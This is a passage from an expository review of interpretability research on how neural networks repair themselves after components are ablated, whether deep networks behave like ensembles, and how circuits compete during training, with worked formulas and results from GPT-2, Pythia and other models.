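The Hydra comparison fits only part of the evidence. At layer 23 of 32, the size of a layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later response, the strongest relationship at any layer. Yet almost all of that response came from late neurons that normally lower the preferred word's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Later attention layers contributed much more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

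Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating single heads in several families of models, including Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using up to a million tokens. The models compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but usually only in part, and the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all self-repair.

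### Rescaling, erasure and suppression

One cause is layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. A head that supports the right word often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. For a head with no other components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

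Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct word's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it (so ΔDE is −0.5), and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% difference in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss. Rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication.

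Another cause is erasure, in which neurons partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. But different prompts involve different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairing neurons on more than 16% of the words with the most repair.

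Attention heads can do something similar through copy suppression, which Callum McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. A copy-suppressing head attends to earlier occurrences of the word the model is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. The negative name movers do this to "Mary". Without the signal from the name movers, the suppressing heads attend about equally to both names.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these causes together in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to the right name, the rest of the network restored 97% of the lost lead. Of those 97 percentage points, weaker copy suppression supplied 32, rescaling about 14, and the net change in all other heads and neurons the remaining 51. That last figure alone does not separate the effect of spare mechanisms from that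 of weaker erasure.

### Spares and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for spare mechanisms. The researchers re-examined the eight known backups in GPT-2 small. Together, the backups added 0.57 to the right name's lead in the intact model and 1.68 after the researchers removed the name movers. The lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers held the backups at their original output, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been supporting the right answer. Rescaling doesn't explain this response, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers held the divisor constant.

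Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that self-repair is the release of "counterweights" that already oppose a signal in the intact model. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then weakened or reversed the signal from these neurons by controlled amounts. If a later component switched on only when the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Most of the responses instead followed a straight line:

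E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution to the verdict. The signal has its normal strength at λ = 1, is absent at λ = 0 and is reversed at λ = −1. Components with a negative γ, called counterweights, contribute more as the signal weakens. Of the 81 components tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 contributed less as the signal weakened and 13 showed no reliable effect. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at two other strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's circuit for naming Mary, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

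These results count against the idea of a dormant mechanism that suddenly switches on. Gong and colleagues also found that removing more name movers gradually increased the backups' contribution. But a negative γ does not show that a head opposed the right answer beforehand. A head that goes from −1.11 to 0 and a head that goes from +0.57 to +1.68 both gain 1.11 when the signal disappears, so they have the same γ. Only the second can supply the answer, because the first has merely stopped opposing it. As a group, the known backups are like the second head.

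Rushing and Nanda provide further evidence that the backup heads can copy names. In more varied text, these heads sometimes do so without any ablation, and they also begin to do so when they receive the input that normally goes to the name movers. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can perform this step, and that the earliest to do so leaves a signal that the step is done. Heads that detect repeated patterns, by contrast, did not seem to have such replacements. The redundancy in this circuit may therefore be limited to its last step, with name movers and backups relying on the same earlier steps. If so, it supports the picture of many parallel heuristics less strongly than several independent routes to "Mary" would.

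### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. They ablated enough name-copying heads to remove a similar contribution from each. They then froze the suppressing heads, the heads that had responded most helpfully ("backups"), or both, so that those heads could not react to the damage. Three of the models show the range:

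| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model repaired slightly more than the whole loss, but mostly because its suppressing heads suppressed the right name less. The largest repaired about a third of the loss. The intact 12B model suppresses the right name much less than the 410M model does, so it has less suppression to release. Its backups still matter, since freezing them increased the damage by 0.30. Some of the drops in the last two columns are larger than the contribution removed, which suggests that other components' responses to the ablation added to the damage.

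The table suggests that smaller models push the right name's score too high and then correct it. This is a simpler explanation for their heavier self-repair than a larger number of redundant heuristics. The comparison covers one task, and even the largest of these models is small by current standards.

### Damage from the ablation itself

Ablation can also put a network in a state that no real input would produce. Setting a head's output to zero is especially risky, because later components may depend on the usual level of that output. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda zeroed a helpful head in the last layer and sometimes saw the right word's logit rise. No heads or neurons came after that head to compensate for its loss, so the whole effect came from rescaling.

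Ahmad and colleagues' scale shows why zero is not a neutral value. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 4 for true statements and 6 for false ones. The midpoint, 5, doesn't indicate either, and each natural value is 1 away from it. Zero is 5 away, on the same side as 4. Zeroing the neuron therefore produces a "true" signal five times as strong as normal, rather than removing the signal. When Ahmad and colleagues swapped in natural values instead of zero, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

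An ablation can also make a component look more specialised than it is. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed essential for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their activity with values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly constant across questions, so the model needed them at their usual level, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

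### One circuit or many

Researchers can also look for redundancy by searching a model for several circuits that each do the same task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained tiny networks to compute simple logical functions and checked every possible circuit. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

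In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report something similar in GPT-2. They searched for a small set of connections that can do a task with all others set to zero, then for another set that overlaps with the first as little as possible. For the task of naming Mary, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one every time. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model normally contains many competing, partly redundant mechanisms for one task.

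The paper's own results give reason to doubt that the larger circuit is a working spare. With the smaller circuit removed and everything else kept, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, no better than chance, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections remained. If the larger circuit were a working spare, we would expect the model to keep answering correctly, unless the 96 connections it shares with the smaller circuit were vital. The search may have found circuits that *could* do the task in isolation, rather than mechanisms that the intact model uses side by side.

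There is also evidence that a model can use many components for a task and still depend on a few that it can't easily replace. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how GPT-2 and three models with 3 to 4 billion weights distinguish living from non-living things. The circuits that could do the task were often large, but disrupting only the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models.

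In three small models, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from one question into another, which often changed the answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the answer. These groups were not redundant backups, since changing either one was enough to change the answer. If anything, such pairs show that the original answer was fragile, and they were more common when the model had been less confident.

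Some differences between circuits come from researchers' choice of settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit using 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the type of ablation and the measure of performance. About half produced a usable circuit. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, though this figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits varied greatly in size. For example, a circuit of 10 connections entirely contained in one of 1,000 has an overlap of just 1%. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed about whether most of the computation happened in early, middle or late layers. Different circuits are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the researchers used the same settings.

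### Before calling a component unimportant

A small drop in performance after ablation does not show that a component is unimportant. An experimenter should also measure the component's direct effect, because a large direct effect with a small drop is a sign of self-repair. Repeating the ablation with later components frozen at their original outputs then shows how much they had compensated for the loss. Freezing the normalisation divisor separately shows how much of the repair came from rescaling.

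The experimenter should also repeat the ablation, replacing the component's output with values from comparable inputs instead of zero. If the two methods give different results, as they did for Yavuz's neurons, the result may depend more on the replacement value than on what the component normally does. Checking individual examples can also reveal a rare mechanism that averages hide.

None of these steps will reveal a backup that does nothing until another component fails. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of that component taken while the rest of the model is intact. The only way to find it is to remove other components too. Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small would take 10,296 experiments, and every group of three 487,344. Their method reduces the work by starting from heads that researchers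 already know to be important, and scoring every other head u by

growth(u) = effect of removing u without the known heads − effect of removing u with them present

A score well above zero means u matters more once the known heads are gone. The method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When the researchers first removed other groups of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the method depends on knowing which heads to remove first. Outside this circuit, the scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair. Even together, these tests can show only that a component is unimportant for the inputs tested and with particular other components removed, not that the network never uses it.

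## Is a deep network an ensemble?

Some researchers describe a whole deep network as an ensemble, a set of predictors with a rule for combining their outputs into one prediction. On this view, a network that still answers correctly after losing a component is like a committee that still reaches the same verdict after losing a member. If this view is right, the mathematics of ensembles should help explain why networks tolerate damage and why extra layers improve them.

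### Why ensembles work

Suppose that n predictors estimate the same quantity and we average their estimates. Each predictor's error has variance s, which measures how widely it scatters, and the errors of any two predictors have correlation r. The variance of the average is then

V = [n·s + n(n − 1)·r·s] / n² = r·s + (1 − r)·s/n

With s = 1, r = 0.3 and n = 10, V is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37, so averaging removes almost two-thirds of the variance. V would be 0.1 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. With r = 0.3, V stays above 0.3 however many predictors are averaged, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share.

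### Unrolling a residual network

The idea that a single network might work this way comes from image recognition. In an ordinary network, each layer replaces its input with something new. A residual network has "skip connections", which add the output of each block (a small group of layers) to the block's input, much as a transformer's layers add to the residual stream. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, wrote out what this means for an input y₀ and three blocks:

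y₁ = y₀ + f₁(y₀)

y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Information can go through each block or skip it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2ⁿ. An ordinary network has only one path through its layers.

These paths are routes for information, not separate predictions that the network adds up. If every block were linear, f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) would equal f₂(y₀) + f₂(f₁(y₀)), and the output would split into one term per path. Real blocks are nonlinear, so this split only loosely describes what the network computes.

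### Deleting and shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues tested the idea on a residual network with 54 blocks and 110 layers, trained to sort small photographs into ten categories. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without skip connections. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one block from the residual network removes half its paths, but the error usually barely changed. The effect was larger, though still modest, only when the deleted block was one that reduces the image's resolution.

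Deleting more blocks raised the error smoothly. With ten blocks gone, only one path in 1,024 remained, and the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the full network. Deleting twenty did severe damage. Swapping pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it put some late processing steps before early ones. Veit and colleagues took these gradual increases as a sign that the network acts like an ensemble, because an ensemble's accuracy also changes gradually as you remove members.

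A smooth decline could also occur because each block makes only a small correction to a running estimate. Removing one correction would then change the estimate only slightly, whether or not any path could classify the image by itself. The contrast with VGG shows that skip connections make a network tolerant of damage, but not that averaging is the reason.

### Short paths and wide networks

Networks learn by following the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It travels backwards from the output and tends to weaken in each block it goes through. In the 54-block network, more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks, but almost all the gradient came from paths that go through only 5 to 17, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues then retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, so that most paths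 were short. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, which is not a significant difference.

Short paths also survive deletion better. If d of n blocks are gone, the share of paths through x blocks that remains is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. After ten deletions from 54 blocks, 34% of the paths through five blocks remain, but only 0.04% of the paths through 27.

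If many short paths do most of the work, a shallow network with several functions side by side in each block should match a deep one. Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, compared the two designs on the same photographs, using about the same number of weights for both networks in each pair:

| Weights | Deep network | Error | Shallow network, four functions per block | Error |
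|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 million | 24 layers | 7.75% | 8 layers | 9.28% |
| 1.0 million | 68 layers | 6.27% | 20 layers | 6.31% |
| 1.7 million | 110 layers | 6.02% | 30 layers | 5.89% |

The shallow design did clearly worse at 8 layers, about the same at 20 and slightly better at 30. Width can therefore replace much of a network's depth, but not all of it. This fits the ensemble view but doesn't prove it, because a wider block can also compute more complicated functions.

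The most influential paths may also change as the network learns. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (Littwin and Wolf, 2016) uses a mathematical model to predict that these paths go through a fraction β/(1 + β) of the layers, where β rises with the overall scale of the weights. As β grows from 0.5 to 2, for example, the fraction rises from a third to two-thirds. With a common choice of starting weights, the fraction is below half. Training then increases the scale, so longer paths gain influence. The model relies on assumptions that Littwin and Wolf acknowledge are false, such as that the inputs to different paths are independent. Its prediction is compatible with the earlier measurements, because the influential paths could grow longer during training and still be short compared with the whole network.

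Dropout builds something like an ensemble on purpose. Each training step switches off different neurons, so training covers a huge number of subnetworks that share their weights. Veit and colleagues cite work by Geoffrey Hinton and others showing that the finished network acts like an average of these subnetworks. Stochastic depth, a similar technique that switches off whole blocks, made the residual network only slightly more tolerant of deletion, so most of the tolerance must come from something else.

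### Averaging or adding

Ensembles can combine predictions in different ways, and the choice affects how confident the result is. Suppose one predictor assigns a statement a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.4. The corresponding odds are 9 to 1 and 2 to 3, and the natural logarithms of those odds are 2.20 and −0.41.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 | 0.65 |
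| Average the log-odds | (2.20 − 0.41) / 2 = 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Add the log-odds | 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.79 | 0.86 |

A transformer's last layer comes closest to adding log-odds, since each component adds its own amount to the log-odds between any two outputs. This is only an approximation because, as Barez and colleagues note, describing the residual stream as a plain sum ignores normalisation. Normalisation rescales the sum, so doubling every contribution would not double the log-odds. The model's confidence depends on how strongly the contributions together support one answer. A component's contribution also need not be a sensible prediction by itself.

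Adding log-odds can produce an answer more confident than any member's. If ten predictors each give a statement a probability of 0.6, their odds of 1.5 to 1 multiply to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 0.98. That is correct if the ten have independent evidence and the statement started out as likely to be true as false. If they all rely on the same clue, the probability should still be 0.6, but adding counts the clue ten times. Training can correct for this by making overlapping contributions smaller. Averaging can never give a higher probability than the most confident member's, though it can exceed most members' when a few are very sure. People who pool forecasts, including bettors in a market, face the same choice between adding and averaging.

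### Rearranging a transformer

Transformers also tolerate the loss of layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test and found that only the first layer was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, although changes to the first layer were catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

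Lad and colleagues suggest that from about halfway through a model's layers, groups of neurons vote for the next token, a stage they call "prediction ensembling". In one test, they trained simple classifiers on neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several neurons beat single-neuron classifiers, and sometimes beat the model itself. This is weak evidence of voting, since a classifier with more information usually does better anyway.

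How robust a model seems also depends on the measure, because a model can lose little accuracy overall and still change its answer in many individual cases. In *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) bypassed every block except the first and last, one at a time, in several models. On general text, bypassing one block of the fully trained OLMo-2 7B changed its most likely next token in 13% of positions on average. The figure was 27% for the 1B version, which has about half as many blocks.

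In *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), Sun, Pickett and colleagues rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 and other models more drastically, without retraining. They ran the layers in random order, in reverse, or side by side with their outputs averaged. Performance fell gradually in all three cases and was better than when they skipped the same layers. Replacing all the middle layers with copies of the centre one did the most damage, much more than skipping them. This suggests that the middle layers are not interchangeable voters, since copies of one could then have replaced the others with little harm.

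The middle layers therefore do different jobs, and some depend on others. When Sun and colleagues ran the layers in parallel, feeding the averaged output back through them two more times improved performance, which suggests that some layers can contribute only after receiving the output of others. Order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning, and running the layers in parallel was especially harmful on a set of school maths problems.

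*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two questions that studies of redundancy often merge: whether one layer can replace another, tested by copying its weights over the other's, and whether two layers can trade positions, with both still running. In every model tested, trading positions changed the predictions no more than replacement did, and usually less. In two Pythia models, the gap between the tests grew during training. A plausible explanation is that training makes layers more specialised but their exact order less important, so they become hard to replace even though the model can tolerate some reordering.

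The two halves of a model also seem to work differently. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half affected later layers much less, although the prediction depended just as much on the second-half layers. So late layers behave more like members of an ensemble, each adjusting the prediction fairly independently, while early layers build on one another's results.

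*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) found little sign that more capable models use a larger share of their layers to build results. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the change from building to refining came at a similar relative depth in small and large models, on easy and hard problems, and in versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The exact point is uncertain, since one measure usually put it 55% to 75% of the way through the network and another at 86% to 97%.

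All these experiments rearrange or remove whole layers, each of which contains thousands of neurons. They can show how layers depend on each other, but not whether the computation inside a layer consists of simple heuristics.

### Do extra layers average out errors?

If layers make similar estimates with unrelated errors, the variance formula implies that squared error should fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of layers. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), using about 200 results from the Chinchilla family of language models. They separated the part of the models' average error that depends on depth from the parts that depend on width and the amount of training data. The depth part fell roughly as 1/depth, with an estimated exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

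Such a curve could also arise without averaging, if each layer took a small step along a smooth path toward the answer. Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks to imitate deeper ones and found that the two processes usually produced different exponents. The exponent rose to about 3 by the end of training when the deeper network followed a smooth path, but stayed near 1 when its layers were unrelated. Smooth paths also gave an exponent near 1 when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues still think averaging is the more likely explanation for language models, though they say they cannot rule out other mechanisms.

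A network may also be a mix, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", one group of layers in Pythia-12B seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group uses it to produce "Seattle". This fits the rearrangement experiments better than a single large ensemble does, because layers within a group can be redundant while the groups still have to run in order.

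Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, derived an exact version of the ensemble formula for a simplified transformer with L layers:

error = C + (A − C)/L

A is the average squared error of one layer's prediction, and C is the part that the layers share. In the earlier formula, A corresponds to s and C to r·s. As the model gets deeper, the second term shrinks toward zero and C remains, so adding layers eventually stops helping. Every layer in this model reads the same fixed input, and the output is the average of the layers' predictions, so the model is an ensemble by design. The researchers saw similar scaling in versions closer to a standard transformer, but they caution that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

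Similarity between layers does not prove that they are redundant. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026), a measure of how many distinct states a model goes through gave scores between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion weights and 32 to 64 layers. Low scores are expected because each state of the residual stream contains everything earlier layers wrote, so neighbouring states will be similar whatever the layers do. Even if L layers wrote completely unrelated information, the score would be only 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Most of the sixteen models tested scored 20% to 44% below that reference, largely because their layers' outputs were correlated. This is some evidence of overlap, but the ensemble formula depends on whether layers make the same *errors*, which the score does not measure.

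### Members that depend on one another

Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. The 2⁵⁴ paths in their network share 54 blocks, and each block lies on half of the paths, so a fault in one block affects half of them. The network therefore has far fewer independent members than paths.

Training also rewards the accuracy of the whole network rather than of each part. A component can be useless as a predictor but valuable because it cancels another component's error, as copy-suppressing heads do. Components also take the outputs of earlier ones as input, so deleting one can change the votes of those that remain, which doesn't happen in an ordinary ensemble. Self-repair is one result.

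Separately trained networks are much closer to independent voters than the parts of a single network are, and averaging their predictions usually gives better results than using any one of them alone. Veit and colleagues note that leading entries in several image-recognition competitions added this step almost as an afterthought. If a single deep network had already averaged away most of its errors, combining it with others would help little. Averaging probably helps because the parts of one network learn together and share many mistakes, while a network with different starting weights makes partly different ones.

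Littwin and Wolf point out that deep residual networks are more accurate than actual ensembles of standard networks, an advantage that their resemblance to an ensemble of shallow networks does not explain. They attribute it to the longer paths that gain influence during training, in which each block can build on the output of earlier blocks.

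## Do heuristics compete during training?

The parts of a deep network learn together, so how strong one part becomes depends on what the others have already learned. Training is therefore the best place to test the strong claim that heuristics gain and lose influence according to how well they perform.

### A shared error

Gradient descent changes a network's weights less as the error shrinks. If one mechanism already gives the right answers, little error remains to train a second mechanism that could also give them. Most training also uses weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight toward zero unless the gradient keeps building it up.

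A toy model shows both effects. Suppose that two mechanisms can each recognise the right answer, and that mechanism *i* adds zᵢ = sᵢwᵢ to its lead over a wrong one. Training can change the weight wᵢ, while sᵢ is fixed and measures how strong the mechanism's cue is. With a total lead of z = z₁ + z₂, the loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−z)) + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

where λ is the strength of weight decay. Gradient descent then changes each weight at the rate

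dwᵢ/dt = sᵢ/(1 + e^z) − λwᵢ

The first term depends on the total lead, whichever mechanism supplies it. The weights settle when the two terms balance, which gives z₁/z₂ = s₁²/s₂².

With λ = 0.01 and s₂ = 1, the second mechanism reaches a lead of 3.4 when it learns alone. If a first mechanism with s₁ = 3 learns alongside it, the total lead is 5.2, of which the second supplies only 0.5. By then, the push from the error is about 1% of its starting value. Without weight decay, the second mechanism would keep growing, but more and more slowly.

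Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced for cases where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) derives a similar result for a simplified network with two linked features, where strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. In one of the paper's examples, a network with 500 neurons was trained to sort points on a plane into two classes. When the points were shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone could separate the classes, the network ignored vertical position, even though this put its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training and weight decay did not help, but penalising large logits instead of large weights did, because it limited the growth of the stronger feature.

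### A small circuit overtakes a large one

In the toy model, both mechanisms grow together and neither replaces the other. Replacement is easiest to see in grokking, where a network gets its training examples right early but does badly on new ones, then much later suddenly improves on them. The best-known case is the modular addition network that memorised its examples before it learned to add by rotation.

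*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) studied grokking on a task called sparse parity. The input was 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output was the product of the numbers at three positions. The network had to learn which three. It had 1,000 neurons and was trained on 1,000 examples. To find the neurons that controlled its predictions, the researchers removed neurons in order, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as the predictions stayed the same.

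After grokking, only six or eight neurons were left in each of five runs. These neurons had been about as strong as the others until shortly before the transition, when their weights grew rapidly and the others' decayed. Eight neurons are enough to give each combination of three inputs its own detector, and the researchers also worked out a way to do the task with six. Training did not select the smallest possible circuit, because a solution with four neurons exists and none of the networks learned it.

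The larger circuit was not a pure lookup table either. In a separate experiment on modular addition, networks got some new sums right before grokking. Their accuracy matched the share of test sums that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped, which suggests they had learned that order doesn't matter.

### Which circuit costs less

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why the general circuit replaces the memorising one. The general circuit works on new examples, but it develops more slowly, so memorisation comes first. It is also more efficient, meaning that it needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. Once it has formed, the network can therefore reduce its loss further by strengthening it and letting weight decay shrink the memorising circuit.

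They also derived how much each circuit should contribute in the end. Let Pᵢ be the overall size of the weights that circuit *i* needs to produce a logit of 1, and suppose that doubling all its weights multiplies its output by 2^κ. If all the circuits give the same answers on the training data, the loss is lowest when

zᵢ is proportional to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2 − κ)), for κ below 2

The toy model above is the case where κ = 1 and Pᵢ = 1/sᵢ. A circuit that needs weights twice as large contributes a quarter as much as its rival if κ = 1 and an eighth as much if κ = 1.2. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. How the network turns weights into outputs can therefore determine whether a less efficient circuit shrinks or disappears.

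In this theory, a memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a general circuit needs no change. There should then be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Below that size, training should favour memorisation. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorising if they continued training it on a small enough part of the same data, which they called ungrokking.

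Experiments confirmed this prediction. On addition modulo 113, networks that had reached 100% accuracy on new sums were trained further on a small subset. Their accuracy on new sums fell to nearly zero, though they still got the training sums right. The drop was sharp, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicted. This is strong evidence of selection, because nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted the general circuit. Near the critical dataset size, at least 6 of 200 networks trained from scratch settled at middling accuracy, which suggests that neither circuit had displaced the other.

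The critical size also depends on a network's history. Networks that had already grokked kept about 70% accuracy on new sums with 800 to 1,000 training examples, whereas one trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. Varma and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their theory, which doesn't explain why grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect to weight decay.

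*Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2023) found that the overall size of the weights does not explain the delay. The researchers removed the smallest weights from networks that had grokked, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. These reduced networks generalized almost as soon as they had learned the training examples. Full networks with equally small weights did not, nor did networks pruned to the same degree by other methods. These results are compatible with the efficiency theory, which concerns the weights needed for a given logit, but they suggest that much of the delay is the time training takes to find the right connections.

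### A head start

Training can also select among mechanisms that are equally good. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on addition modulo 59, for which a network can place the numbers on any of 29 circles. The random starting weights contain traces of all 29 at similar strengths, but only three to five circles remain after training.

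A circle's initial strength predicted its survival well (correlation 0.85). To test whether initial strength was also a cause, the researchers changed it for one circle. That circle nearly always survived if they made it much stronger than the rest and rarely did if they made it much weaker. Because the circles are mathematically equivalent, their "fitness" is largely their initial strength. The pressure on them came from limited resources. More circles survived when the network had more numbers to represent each input, and fewer did when weight decay was stronger. Without weight decay, all the circles survived, but the network did badly on new sums.

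The surviving circles also depended on one another. With only one circle left in place, the network could not do the task. With two, the error was still considerable, and with three it was almost zero. When Ding and colleagues started a network with just one circle, training revived others and the network ended up with four.

### Rivals that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports an even closer mix of competition and cooperation. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in the prompt to do a new task without changing its weights. In some experiments, this ability appears during training and later fades.

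The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character for the network to label. One of the first two was always the same kind of character as the third. A network can solve this task in two ways:

| Strategy | How it finds the label |
|---|---|
| In-context | Finds the matching character in the prompt and copies the label beside it |
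| Hybrid | Remembers which label the character had in training, finds that label in the prompt and copies it |

The strategies give the same answer on ordinary sequences but different answers when the two labels in the prompt are swapped. On this test, the network first followed the in-context strategy, then a mixture, and finally the hybrid one.

Both strategies used the same attention heads in layer 2, which copy a label to the output. The shift between strategies happened in layer 1, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to the current one. When the researchers replaced layer 2 in earlier saved copies of the network with its final version, the copies' behaviour barely changed, except in those from very early in training. When they froze layer 1 partway through training, the shift stopped.

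The strategy that eventually won also seems to have helped the losing one, in-context learning, to develop. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data with labels that changed from one sequence to the next, so that only the in-context strategy could work. If the strategies were only rivals, this should have helped in-context learning, but the network learned much more slowly. When they supplied layer 2 from a network that had ended up with the winning hybrid strategy, in-context learning appeared quickly.

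That layer might still have carried traces of earlier in-context learning, so they repeated the test with networks trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Layer 2 helped only if it was taken from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching to the original data no longer produced in-context learning at all, so the hybrid strategy helps in-context learning develop at one stage of training but prevents it at another.

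Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a simple loss function:

L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + αC

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context and hybrid strategies, and both depend on some of the same learned parameters. C is large when the unshared parts of both strategies are strong at the same time, and α sets how heavily this is penalized. Either strategy can remove most of the loss, but if μ is above zero, only the hybrid can remove all of it. The hybrid is also slower to learn by design. In simulations, the in-context strategy formed first and then disappeared.

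If μ is zero, the faster strategy should stay. To make in-context learning equally good in the real network, the researchers put an exact copy of the third character in the prompt instead of a different drawing of it. In-context learning then persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, but that test is weaker because in-context learning had not completely faded there even with the original data.

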